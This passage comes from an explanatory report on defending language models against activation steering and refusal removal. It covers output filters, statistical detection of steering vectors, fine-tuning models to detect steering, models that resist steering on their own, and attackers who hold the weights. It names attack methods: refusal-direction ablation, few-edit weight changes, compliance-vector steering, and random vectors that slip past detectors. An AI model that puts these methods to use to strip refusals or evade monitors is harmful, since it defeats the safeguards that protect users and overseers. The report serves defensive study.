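A filter's usefulness also depends on how rare harmful answers are. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and its steered model gives 385 harmful answers, as in the earlier calculation for Llama 3. A filter that catches 95% of them would let 19 through. If it also blocked 1% of harmless replies, it would block about 10,000 of them, or 27 for every harmful answer it caught. The operator could use a second, slower classifier to recheck the blocked replies.

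### Detecting a steering vector

An operator needs to detect steering vectors only if someone else might have added them, either by tampering with the server or through a modified copy of the software that the operator doesn't fully trust.

If the operator knows which vector v to look for, it can compare an activation h with the activation μ that it would expect for the same prompt without steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give the best statistic for this under a simple model of ordinary variation:

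s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. Dividing by that variation gives more weight to movement in directions where the activations usually stay still. The ratio of signal to noise is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

so detection gets easier as steering gets stronger. Suppose v has length one, activations vary by 0.5 in every direction, and the attacker uses a coefficient of 2. The ratio is then 2/0.5 = 4. If the operator raises an alarm at 3, it catches 84% of steered activations and flags about 0.1% of normal ones. In practice, it would rarely know the attacker's vector, and it would have to estimate μ for every prompt.

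Fonseca Rivera and Africa used this reasoning to argue that a model could learn to detect steering in its own activations. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether somebody had added a vector for a concept, such as "London", and to name the concept. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the added vectors. After training, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% and named the right concept 71.2% of the time, while Llama 3 8B detected 43.3%. None of the seven reported a vector when there wasn't one.

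These rates apply only to vectors like those in the training data. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was at least 89% for vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more to the training vectors. It fell to between 1% and 9% for three methods with similarities below 0.3, and to zero for a random direction. The zero is expected, because the model was trained to ignore random vectors. But Korznikov and colleagues used random vectors to weaken refusal, so a safety detector would have to catch them.

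Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. After training, all five models tested on factual questions were more likely to give the wrong answer that a vector pushed them towards, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because the original models produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

The effect on safety was worse. Without steering, the trained Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before training. When steered with a compliance vector, it complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original model at every steering strength. The training also weakened other abilities in some models. Gemma's score on arithmetic problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though scaling down the trained changes by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. A developer could avoid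 these problems by using a separate monitor for detection and leaving the main model unchanged.

Some models resist steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoder features to steer models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Smaller models did so less often. They found 26 features linked to this behaviour, and switching them off reduced repeated attempts to answer by 25%.

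A rate of 3.8% offers no real protection. Strengthening the behaviour could also backfire, since McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish hostile from helpful steering. A model that resisted all steering would also resist a developer's attempts to steer it towards safer answers.

### What if the attacker has the weights?

The strongest objection to all these defences is that anyone who holds the weights can undo them. An attacker with the weights doesn't have to run the filter, respect a limit on steering strength or retest anything, and can fine-tune away the refusals the developer trained in. If the developer adds protections to a model that is already public, the attacker can keep using the old version.

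The attack also needs few edits and no fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues found that ten edits chosen on a small set of requests achieved, on average, 85% of the success of all 96. Newer models aren't consistently more resistant either. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases of open-weight models, with the same search budget for each. After Young removed refusal directions, the share of refusals that remained was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher in the newer releases than in the older ones. After a more flexible edit that doesn't rely on a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one of the increases clearly exceeded the variation between runs.

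Making an attack take more work protects open-weight models less than it seems, because attackers can share the modified model. Suppose a defence raises the time an expert needs to remove refusal from one hour to 100 hours. If 10,000 people then download the modified model, that is 36 seconds of expert work per person. Uncensored models are already easy to find, so most people who want one never have to carry out an attack.

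The extra work still somewhat delays the first good version without refusals after a model's release. It also hinders people who can't use a shared copy, such as someone who has stolen the weights of a company's private model. A defence can also make the result less useful if removing refusal damages the model. But these benefits are hard to measure, and a developer shouldn't count on them for abilities that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands. It would have to keep those abilities out of the model or keep the weights private.

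The objection is much weaker when the developer keeps the weights. A prompt attacker can't switch off latent adversarial training, and a customer of a steering service can't remove the service's output filter. A defence that fails against weight editing may still be well worth having against these attackers.
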